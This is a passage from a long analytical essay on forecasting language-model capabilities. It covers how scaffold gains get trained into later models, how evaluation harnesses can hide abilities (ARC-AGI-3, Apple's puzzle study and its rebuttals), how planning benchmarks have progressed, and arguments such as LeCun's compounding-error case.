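A gain of 5 would put the scaffolded model about 21 months ahead, and a gain of 20 about 39 months. The lags in the table are much shorter, probably because developers also improve their data and training methods. Training a scaffold's function into a model can be far cheaper than making the model large enough not to need the scaffold.

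Davidson and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any single estimate, because they ran no experiments of their own and researchers tend to publish on benchmarks that favour their method. The measure also doesn't work for most agent scaffolds, since no amount of pretraining lets a model run code or browse the web without tools. They first estimated the gain from chain of thought at above 9 on many benchmarks, but found smaller gains when they used data from newer models. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to project such gains over time and acknowledges that this involved a lot of guesswork.

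### Forecasting with two levels of effort

Pimpale and colleagues forecast agents' scores directly, with separate curves for simple and elaborate scaffolds. They first fitted a straight line from a leading model's release date, t, to its Elo rating, z, which comes from people choosing between pairs of chatbot answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, σ, from the rating to the benchmark score:

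z = ct + d

score = σ(ez + f)

The constants c, d, e and f come from past models. The low forecast used only the paper's own runs of 17 models in the simple scaffold. The high forecast also used the best scores from public leaderboards.

| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | January 2028 |
| Best public scaffolds | 87% | March 2026 |

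Scores with simple loops rose much faster than the low forecast. Mini-SWE-agent passed 54% six months earlier than forecast. By September 2026, Vals AI had recorded 97% with nearly the same loop. This was at least 16 months before the low forecast's date for 90%, and no more than about six months after the date forecast for the best scaffolds. On this benchmark, the curve that included scaffolded results therefore better predicted how later models would perform in a simple loop.

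The forecast also implies how long scores with the simple scaffold should take to match those with a better one. On this kind of S-shaped curve, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score, rises by the same amount each year. Going from 54% to 90% in two years is a rise of about 1.0 a year. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scaffold gain, from 33% to 62.2%, is a rise of 1.2, so scores with the simple scaffold should have taken about 14 months to catch up, but they took only 7 to 11 months.

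Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they were based mostly on models from before developers began training for long chains of thought. SWE-bench scores may also overstate the progress, since models have memorized some of the answers. The two forecasts for January 2026 were much closer on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues attribute this to people having put less work into scaffolds for Cybench, so a small gain from scaffolds may just mean that few people have tried to improve them.

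### Predictions from 2023 and 2024

Alignment researchers were arguing about the future of scaffolds in 2023, and their predictions have had mixed results. One side expected growing gaps between a model's immediate answers, its answers after written reasoning and its results with tools. This has held up for hard tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved twice as many of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could reason first. The same side also expected that the gap could close on easier questions, and it can.

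But that side was wrong about training. It expected training on the final result of a whole task to make only a marginal difference, probably less than training on human preferences had. ReTool's large gain in competition mathematics came from this kind of training. The other side predicted that such training would matter a great deal and that detailed scaffolds would become less important, which is closer to what happened with SWE-agent. It also predicted that reasoning inside the network would replace written chains of thought, but the same Opus 4.5 results suggest that this hasn't happened so far.

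Another prediction, made at even odds, was that splitting a task among separate model sessions would help about as much as chain of thought. Later evidence leans against it. On BrowseComp, a single agent that discarded old history achieved most of the gain that Kimi K2.5 got from using subagents. Brilliantov and colleagues found no significant gain from helper agents.

One participant predicted that, on many tasks, someone would build a clumsy scaffold that did passably well before anyone trained a model to do the task well. This is close to the leading-indicator hypothesis. The ARC-AGI-1 and SWE-bench results fit the prediction.

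In 2024, one scaffold raised GPT-4o's score on ARC-AGI-1 from 5% to 43%, and another nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on SWE-bench. Sceptics were arguing by then that the underlying model limited what agents could do and that better scaffolds could do little about it, which was too strong given these results. They also expected models to gain more from learning through experience than from a carefully designed loop of thinking and acting. That looks right, given how much reinforcement learning has since improved tool use.

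### What forecasters and safety evaluators can infer

If developers care about a task and a program can score it, forecasters can reasonably plan for a newer model with a simple scaffold to match today's best scaffolded result within about a year. This is a planning assumption based on a handful of selected cases, not a measured rate. It is less reliable when the scaffold's gain comes from outside information or a very large number of samples, so forecasters should check how many samples a result took before extrapolating from it.

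Cost limits on benchmarks can hide this kind of warning. Greenblatt's program search was ineligible for the main ARC prize, partly because it used too much computation. Greenblatt argues that if a method can do a task at ten times the cost of human labour, it will probably cost far less within a few years. An evaluator who excludes expensive methods would learn of the ability only after its cost had fallen.

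Safety evaluators have a more immediate reason to test with good scaffolds, because anyone with access to a model can build a scaffold for it. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous abilities with the best available scaffolds and other improvements, and treating the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. They also suggest a safety buffer, where developers add protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a test task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts.

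A model's failure, even with an elaborate scaffold, is much weaker evidence about its successors than a success would be. AutoGPT in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 both failed at work that later models did with less help. So an evaluator who finds that a model can't complete a dangerous task should repeat the test on the next model, even if the scaffold was the best available.

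## Telling a missing ability from a blocked one

A failed test can also be misleading about a model's abilities. Qwen3.8-27B's low score in Goose, for example, came largely from a mismatch with that harness and was little evidence of what the model could do. A model can only show an ability through a delivery mechanism, meaning the conditions under which it receives a task and returns an answer. These include how much it can write, what it can remember from earlier steps, the format of its input and the tools it can call. A model lacks an ability if it would fail under any version of these conditions that doesn't supply the ability from outside. An ability is blocked if the model has it but the conditions keep the model from showing it.

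A missing ability and a blocked one can both produce a score of zero. To tell them apart, a tester can hold the weights, the tasks and the reasoning effort fixed, change one delivery condition, and see whether the failure goes away. The change must not reveal anything about the solution. Raising the output limit and letting the model keep its own notes between steps both qualify, but giving it a hint does not, and giving it a tool that does part of the work usually doesn't. Scores vary between identical runs, so each condition needs several runs.

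If changing the delivery conditions removes a failure, the old conditions were blocking the ability, and if the failure only shrinks, they were part of the problem. A failure that persists is harder to interpret, because some other condition may be at fault, or the block may be inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses models that can answer questions about what another player believes but don't act on the answer in a game. They may lack the capacity, they may have it but not use it unprompted, or their representation of the other player's beliefs may not be connected to their choice of action. Prompting a model to consider those beliefs first helps, which favours the second explanation. To test the third, researchers would have to alter the model's internal representation of those beliefs during play and see whether its moves change. Changing delivery conditions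 is therefore better for showing that an ability is present than that it is absent.

### ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games, each shown as a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal over several levels. The score for each level is based on

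(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the score for each level is capped slightly above the human baseline. When ARC Prize released the benchmark, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored 0.5% or less, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

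ARC Prize at first treated the low scores as a lack of ability. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what an action did but didn't work out a rule of the game from it. They mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and sometimes won a level without understanding why. GPT-5.5 tended to name the right idea and then go back to considering other kinds of game.

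In July 2026, OpenAI identified the official harness as another possible cause, because it discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Losing this reasoning could make a model keep reopening settled questions, as GPT-5.5 did. It is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7, which tended to adopt a wrong theory and stick to it.

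OpenAI ran Sol again, this time retaining its reasoning and using compaction instead of the cut-off. Its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

This is close to the test described above, since the weights stayed the same and the new settings only preserved what the model had already seen or thought. But OpenAI changed two settings at once and published no separate scores for them. Its version also set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, though the two are similar here because most of the text consists of grids in which each character is one token. The score also squares efficiency, so a model that already completed every level could triple its score by using about 40% fewer actions. Even so, the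 harness was clearly blocking a good deal of what Sol could do. Sol still fell short of the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, so retaining its memory didn't fully fix the failure.

ARC Prize began reporting both kinds of result when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The scores in its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, come from the semi-private set of 55 games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' APIs. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward any visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context-management features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

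| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning could not make up for what the standard harness lost. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort, and the adapter run cost less.

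At the effort level in the bottom row, there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, so the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% probably comes mostly from how the adapter handles the history. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but it may be that the model can carry forward thinking it does in the visible reply, while its private reasoning disappears. These are inferences from single runs, and OpenAI doesn't let outsiders see the reasoning that the adapter retains.

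On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is the fair comparison, because the 99.9% for Astra that news reports often compare with Sol's 7.8% came from a different harness. The improvement between models is still very large, but part of it may be that Astra copes better with the standard harness. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact, with a shorthand that Astra made up for tracking objects, controls and plans. To that extent, Astra itself was doing some of the work of preserving memory that Sol needed a better harness for.

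Sol's 38.3% and Astra's 99.9% aren't comparable either, because Sol's score is from the public set and Astra's is from the semi-private set. It isn't clear which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize describes them as harder in its current testing policy. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

ARC Prize reports both harnesses because they "answer different evaluation questions". The standard harness compares models through one minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. In a response added to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said that testers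 may also use general-purpose settings available to every API customer if they report the settings and the cost, but may not use a harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. The adapter's score is the relevant one for judging whether Astra can learn these games at all.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

A dispute the year before was harder to settle. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other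 two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, made 25 attempts at each size. They had no tools and had to list every move within 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked the list, and a single illegal move meant failure. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they had tokens to spare. Including a solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

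Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the results reflected limits on output rather than reasoning. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens can hold the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. The River Crossing test had a worse flaw. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet models scored zero for not solving it. Lawsen also had several models write a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges that the trials were too few for a firm result.

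But most models failed with fewer than nine disks, when the answer still fits easily. Lawsen argues that they chose to stop early, and one model did write that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This can't explain most of the failures that Shojaee and colleagues examined. With eight disks, the solution takes 255 moves, and the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50. A model that was shortening its answer would stop or abbreviate, not make an illegal move.

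Shojaee and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and answered their critics in an appendix to a revised version. They removed the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks and the River Crossing results above five pairs. They argued that the main finding still held because most models failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, raised the problem of accumulating errors, which McAteer also blames for AutoGPT's failures. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it would solve nine disks about 3% of the time and ten disks about 0.1% of the time. A small, constant error rate could therefore produce what looks like a sudden collapse in reasoning. The fit isn't perfect, since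 Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens and found that the model still failed at about the same puzzle sizes, though this only rules out errors from unlucky sampling.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, came closest to testing the delivery explanation directly. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Having two copies of the model take turns made things worse, because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress. The team compared Gemini's results with their estimates of Claude's and DeepSeek's from Apple's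 graphs, so the weights differed as well as the answer length. The experiment therefore can't show how much the shorter answers helped Gemini, but it does show that Gemini still failed when output length was no longer a problem.

Gemini reliably solved some solvable River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had little trouble with small puzzles that use a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. The hardest puzzle was five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So neither the number of pairs nor the length of the solution explains the failures in River Crossing, and the models that failed with three pairs had a weakness that Gemini didn't share.

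Other critics gave the models tools. Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini, working only in text, sometimes declared solvable River Crossing puzzles logically impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved one with 20 pairs and a boat for four. It simulated its first plan, which failed, and switched to another. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, had the same interpreter but submitted an invalid solution without detecting the error. Both models solved the smaller puzzles with code. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, also found that reasoning models with tools did better than ordinary models with the same tools. With tools, the models could solve River Crossing and the blocks puzzle but still failed on some other problems.

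Shojaee and colleagues object that such tests don't address their question, which was whether a model can carry out the steps itself. They add that its training data probably already contains code that solves these puzzles. They compare a model using tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it narrows the conclusion, because a student who makes a slip in a 255-step calculation may still understand the method.

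The strongest evidence left for Apple's account comes from the tests that gave models the algorithm. For the Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm determines every move, so the models only had to follow it, but they still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. The checkers result is weaker evidence than Shojaee and colleagues suggest, because the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a trial-and-error search, which leaves the model to find out which moves lead to a dead end.

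The part of the finding that held up is that several reasoning models of 2025 made mistakes when carrying out a long, exact procedure in text, well before they ran out of room. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 paper covering twelve AI systems and eight kinds of task, supports this. It found that accuracy on exact chains of steps collapsed between 19 and 31 steps, and that handing the work to a tool was far more reliable. The threshold must depend on the task, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi. The larger claim, that the models faced a fundamental barrier to reasoning, did not hold up, because replies showed that some of the puzzles were impossible and that models that couldn't list the moves could often write a program that did.

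### When the change supplies the missing ability

If testers may keep changing the conditions until a model succeeds, they can blame any failure on the conditions rather than on a missing ability. In an extreme example, ARC Prize has published a harness that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying a person's moves. That score isn't evidence that the model could already play the games, because the moves came from a person. Whether a success shows that a model already had an ability depends on what the new conditions add.

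| Change | What comes from outside the model | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model's own reasoning | Storage | The model was losing work it had already done |
| Replace old text with the model's own summary | Storage, and usually the decision when to summarise | Same |
| Request the answer in parts | Storage, and sometimes a record of the current position | A long answer was the obstacle, or keeping track of the position was |
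| Add a code interpreter | Exact computation | The model can write a program that solves the problem |
| Add a strategy written by people | Part of the solution | The model can follow the strategy |
| Replay a person's moves | The whole solution | Nothing about the model |

The first two rows pass the test for almost any claim, but whether the lower rows pass depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model doesn't know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, giving it an interpreter is fair, because the model still has to write the program. It isn't fair if the claim is that the model can't work through 255 moves without a mistake, because the interpreter would work through them instead.

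Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of change. Claude Opus 5 had an official score of 30.16%. With a shell, file search and a complete log of the game, it scored 99.95% over 25 games and wrote 734 scripts. Strands Agents presents the difference as intelligence that goes unused without a harness. That is probably true of some of the difference, since the log preserves the history. But the scripts also did computation outside the model, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. ARC Prize gave Astra a similar set-up, and Astra built search programs and models of the games. ARC Prize treats such scores as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no code interpreter.

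A memory aid can also give a model hints about how to solve a task. The scratchpad that Song and colleagues used let a model save its position and continue a long answer in a new step, but the prompt also included human-written worked examples of the same kind of puzzle. If a model improved with this scratchpad, the improvement might have come from the examples. A cleaner experiment would include the same examples in both conditions and add the storage to only one.

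A harness that contains part of a solution can also make a real obstacle look harmless. One that researchers built around three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but left it at 0% on yet another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from the first result that neither the grid format nor the API was limiting the models. But a model with a ready-made strategy has less to work out over many turns, so it loses less when the harness discards its reasoning. OpenAI's experiment later showed that how the harness used the API mattered a great deal for a model that had to find its own strategy.

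Two precautions make it harder to explain away every failure. Anyone who suspects a block should name the condition in advance and accept the result if removing it makes no difference. If output length caused the Tower of Hanoi failures, for example, shorter answers should have helped, but Gemini still failed with them, which counts against that explanation. Testers should also make the same change for a model they expect to lack the ability. If the weaker model then succeeds too, the change may have supplied what was missing. On the 20-pair River Crossing puzzle, GPT-4o failed with the same interpreter that o4-mini used successfully, so the interpreter can't have supplied everything the puzzle required.

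## When a claim about model limits describes only one generation

A test can show that a model really lacks an ability and still tell us little about later models. Researchers have often stated such results as facts about language models in general. The record of absorption suggests an argument against doing so:

1. A model that lacks some function, F, fails at a task.
2. The same model does much better when a scaffold supplies F.
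3. Developers train F into a later model of the same kind, which then does the task without the scaffold.
4. The failure was therefore a fact about a generation of models, not about the whole kind.

The later model's success by itself refutes a claim about every model of its kind, because one counterexample is enough. The scaffolded result shows what the failing model was missing, so it can cast doubt on the general claim before any model refutes it. The argument also depends on the later model being "of the same kind", which some critics dispute.

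Many people draw the stronger conclusion that today's limits will disappear in the same way. This conclusion generalizes from past cases, so it could be wrong even if the argument holds for all of them.

### Planning from 2022 to 2026

In Blocksworld, a classic planning test, the solver lists the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark that includes such problems, reported that even GPT-4 failed most of them. It concluded that "as of right now" language models were poor at reasoning about actions, and offered the benchmark as a way to measure progress. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and Guan stated that language models can't plan, without limiting the claim to current models. They proposed a setup they called LLM-Modulo, in which a model suggests plans and outside programs verify them.

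In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly tested GPT-4 on planning, graph colouring and an arithmetic game. GPT-4 did significantly better when a reliable outside program checked its answers, and much worse when it criticised its own. Most of the gain remained when the scaffold simply prompted GPT-4 again after a wrong answer. GPT-4 could therefore sometimes propose correct answers that it couldn't reliably recognise as correct.

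OpenAI's o1 was the first model to do well on these problems without a verifier attached. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested models on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%, and o1-preview solved 97.8%. In Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the names of the objects and actions, no ordinary model reached 5%, while o1-preview solved 52.8%. But o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 problems that needed at least 20 moves. Given 100 impossible problems, it recognised only 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

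In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set far harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a program. For comparison, they ran classical planners, search programs built for such tasks, for up to 30 minutes per task. They then repeated the test with random strings in place of all the names, a change that doesn't affect a classical planner.

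| Tasks solved out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every classical planner in four of the eight domains and trailed the best one in the other four. Its worst domain was Rovers, where it solved 16 tasks and a classical planner solved 34. It often recognised four of the domains from their structure despite the random names, which might have helped. But its total fell by seven tasks across those four domains and by seven across the four it never recognised, so familiarity probably doesn't explain much of its score.

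In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Pro, their own company's model, finds the shortest plans. After seeing one worked example, it did so for some Blocksworld problems with over 100 goal blocks. But the paper's emphasis on near-perfect optimality is too generous, because about 58% of the plans on this set of problems were valid and 21% were as short as possible. When each tower held two goal blocks that got in each other's way, the share of shortest plans fell to 10%. Gemini seems to have learned a good strategy for the simpler arrangement and to use a wasteful one when that strategy doesn't work.

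Planning therefore fits the argument fairly well, although it is hard to show that training in verification caused the improvement, because the newer models may also be larger or have better data. R1, whose training on checkable answers is public, solved 97% of the Blocksworld problems that Valmeekam and colleagues used.

### Whether reasoning models are a different kind of system

Some critics accept these results but deny that they refute the original claim. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) put o1 in a new category, the large reasoning model. Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs" and guessed that it searched among possible chains of thought before answering. If so, o1's success would be no better evidence about ordinary language models than GPT-4's success with an outside verifier was.

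The critics' claim has held up well for models without reasoning training, which were still poor planners three years after the first *PlanBench* results. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model released in April 2025, solved 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks but none of the tasks with random names.

The idea that reasoning models are fundamentally different from other language models has held up less well. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, accept that R1 has the same architecture as other language models and generates every token in the same way. Training has changed only which outputs are likely. They describe this training as partly compiling a verifier's signal into the model, which is close to describing absorption, with the verifier as the scaffold component.

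They still doubt that the result is reasoning, and suggest that training is "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". If a model is retrieving patterns, it should fail on problems much larger than those it trained on. The drop in o1-preview's score on longer problems fits this prediction. In later tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps, which fits less easily, but outsiders don't know what problems GPT-5 trained on.

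A critic can consistently claim that language models plan badly if they use "language model" only for systems without reasoning training. But that claim is about one way of training models, so it doesn't apply to most of the leading models now sold as language models. The critic also needs to state this definition before a counterexample appears. Otherwise they could reclassify every model that succeeds, and no result could prove the claim wrong.

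### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, offered a mathematical reason to expect a permanent limit. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the model outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

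P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004%. The slides describe this as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". McAteer explains AutoGPT's failures with the same arithmetic, using steps in place of tokens.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) sets out the three assumptions the formula needs: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

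The assumption about recovery matters most for reasoning models, which can correct a wrong step before they answer. Miranda suggests modelling this with two states, on track and off track. If the model leaves the track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, the chance that it is on track settles at

r / (e + r)

With e at 1% and r at 20%, that is about 95%, however long the answer is. Miranda proposes this as a hypothesis and hasn't yet tested it.

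In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how errors accumulate. They gave models a table of words with a number for each, then had them look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. Without written reasoning, the best of the small open models they compared almost always got the first turn right, but had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns.

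To find out why, they planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more mistakes a model made later, and larger models were just as vulnerable. LeCun's formula overestimated these models' accuracy because each error made the next more likely. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) also found that errors accumulate in earlier language models. But Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be partly because the record leaves out their earlier reasoning, and removing the record also helped the ordinary models.

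Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and found the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could handle at most six words without written reasoning, while R1 handled over 100 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5 would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step to do this. The task is simple and a model could do parts of it in parallel, so harder work would probably have a higher error rate.

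Even if all three assumptions hold, the formula doesn't set a fixed limit. The number of steps a model can complete with probability s, if it gets each step right with probability p, is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9% the length rises to about 693 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore allows tasks about ten times as long, and the formula sets no lower limit on the error rate.

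Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, challenge the assumption of a uniform error rate. They cite evidence that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend much on distant context, and propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of these key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the much lower rate for the rest. Suppose that 90 tokens in 1,000 are key ones with an error rate of 0.5%, and the rest are always right. The answer is then correct 64% of the time, compared with 0.7% if every token had that error rate. But if the share of key tokens stays constant, success still declines exponentially with length, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues' stronger conclusion requires k to grow more slowly than n, which they propose but haven't measured.

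*ThinkRetrieve* (Singh, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which longer reasoning brought smaller gains or even lower accuracy, partly because errors compounded. How fast errors compound depends on the model and its training, so we can't conclude from the formula alone that models of this kind will always fail at long tasks.

LeCun also argued that a model can't devote more computation to a harder question, because the computation per token is constant. As LeCun acknowledged, though, total computation is proportional to the number of tokens, and reasoning models can write more tokens when a problem is hard. In the same interview, LeCun predicted that systems able to plan their answers would have a blueprint "extremely different" from that of models that predict one token at a time. The Blocksworld results are evidence against that prediction, at least for planning in text.

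LeCun hasn't changed this view. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes a talk from September 2025, a year after o1. According to an April 2026 account from Brown University, LeCun argued that safe and useful action requires a world model, which predicts the results of an action. He said such a model has to learn from images, video and other sensory data. Text puzzles with fully stated rules don't test that claim.

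### What success with tools supports

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, draws a different lesson from recent progress. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argues that Claude Code is good because it is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines a neural network with explicit rules and programs. He points to a core part of its code with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep, and adds that a model that calls code relies on symbolic AI for an important part of the work.

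If this is right, successes with tools support building hybrids, as Marcus has recommended for 25 years, but don't refute claims about what a network can do alone. Results from *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) partly support this view. With GPT-5.4, a hybrid that passes the search to a conventional planner solved every problem in three of four *PlanBench* sets and over 90% in the other. GPT-5.4 alone did much worse. Gemini-3-flash, however, averaged about 97% with or without the planner, so it didn't need the hybrid on these problems.

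Marcus is right that training doesn't build code execution into a network. The branching rules in Claude Code probably matter less, since Liu and Han found that a bare loop did about as well on average. Scores with such a loop also differ widely between models. The models Corrêa and colleagues tested planned without any tools, so a hybrid design can't explain that result.

The stronger case for hybrids is that they can use less energy and time, which can make them the better choice even for a task that a model can do alone. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, describes a hybrid that used nearly 100 times less energy than a language-model approach, though he notes that its builders designed it for a specific purpose and that hybrids are no panacea. In Valmeekam and colleagues' tests, a classical planner solved every Blocksworld problem in about 0.12 seconds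 each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds and got some wrong.

Evidence for hybrids doesn't support every critic of language models. According to Scientific American, LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. LeCun and Marcus both think current language models have basic limits, but would replace them with very different systems.

### Whether today's limits will fall too

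Sceptics can fairly object to the broader prediction that present limits will also disappear, because people remember the functions that models absorbed and forget the ones they didn't. A list of successes is therefore weak evidence of how often absorption happens. A fairer test starts from limits that someone wrote down beforehand, such as those in Valmeekam and colleagues' criticisms of o1-preview.

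| Shortcoming of o1-preview, 2024 | Later evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Solved 23.6% of problems that needed 20 or more moves | Newer models wrote several valid plans of over 200 steps | Much reduced |
| Fell from 97.8% to 37.3% with random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 tasks to 231 | Much reduced |
| Recognised 27% of impossible problems | Kambhampati and colleagues still describe invented plans in 2025 | Not resolved by then |
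| Cost far more to run than a classical planner | Corrêa and colleagues report orders of magnitude more energy | Remains |
| Couldn't guarantee a correct plan | Language models still can't | Remains |

LeCun's 2024 slides contain another list of things language models were not good for, including reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools such as search engines and calculators. Models have since improved greatly at all of these. The slides also listed giving consistently factual answers and taking account of events after training. Models still make factual errors and have to look up recent events.

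On both lists, limits on skills mostly weakened within about two years, while limits on guarantees and current information did not. This supports a modest version of the prediction, for skills that developers care about and can check automatically. The evidence is limited, because two lists are a small sample and critics tend to choose things that current models do badly. Self-correction has improved more slowly than planning. Huang and colleagues claimed in their 2023 paper only that models couldn't self-correct their reasoning "yet", and newer models still often fail to tell which of their answers are wrong.

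The other objection is that nobody can refute "the next model will do it", because there is always another model. This is correct, but a prediction with a date and a test can be refuted. For example, someone could predict that by the end of 2027 a model without tools will solve 34 of 45 new Rovers tasks, matching the best classical planner in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16, so the prediction is plausible but could easily fail.

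### How claims about limits age

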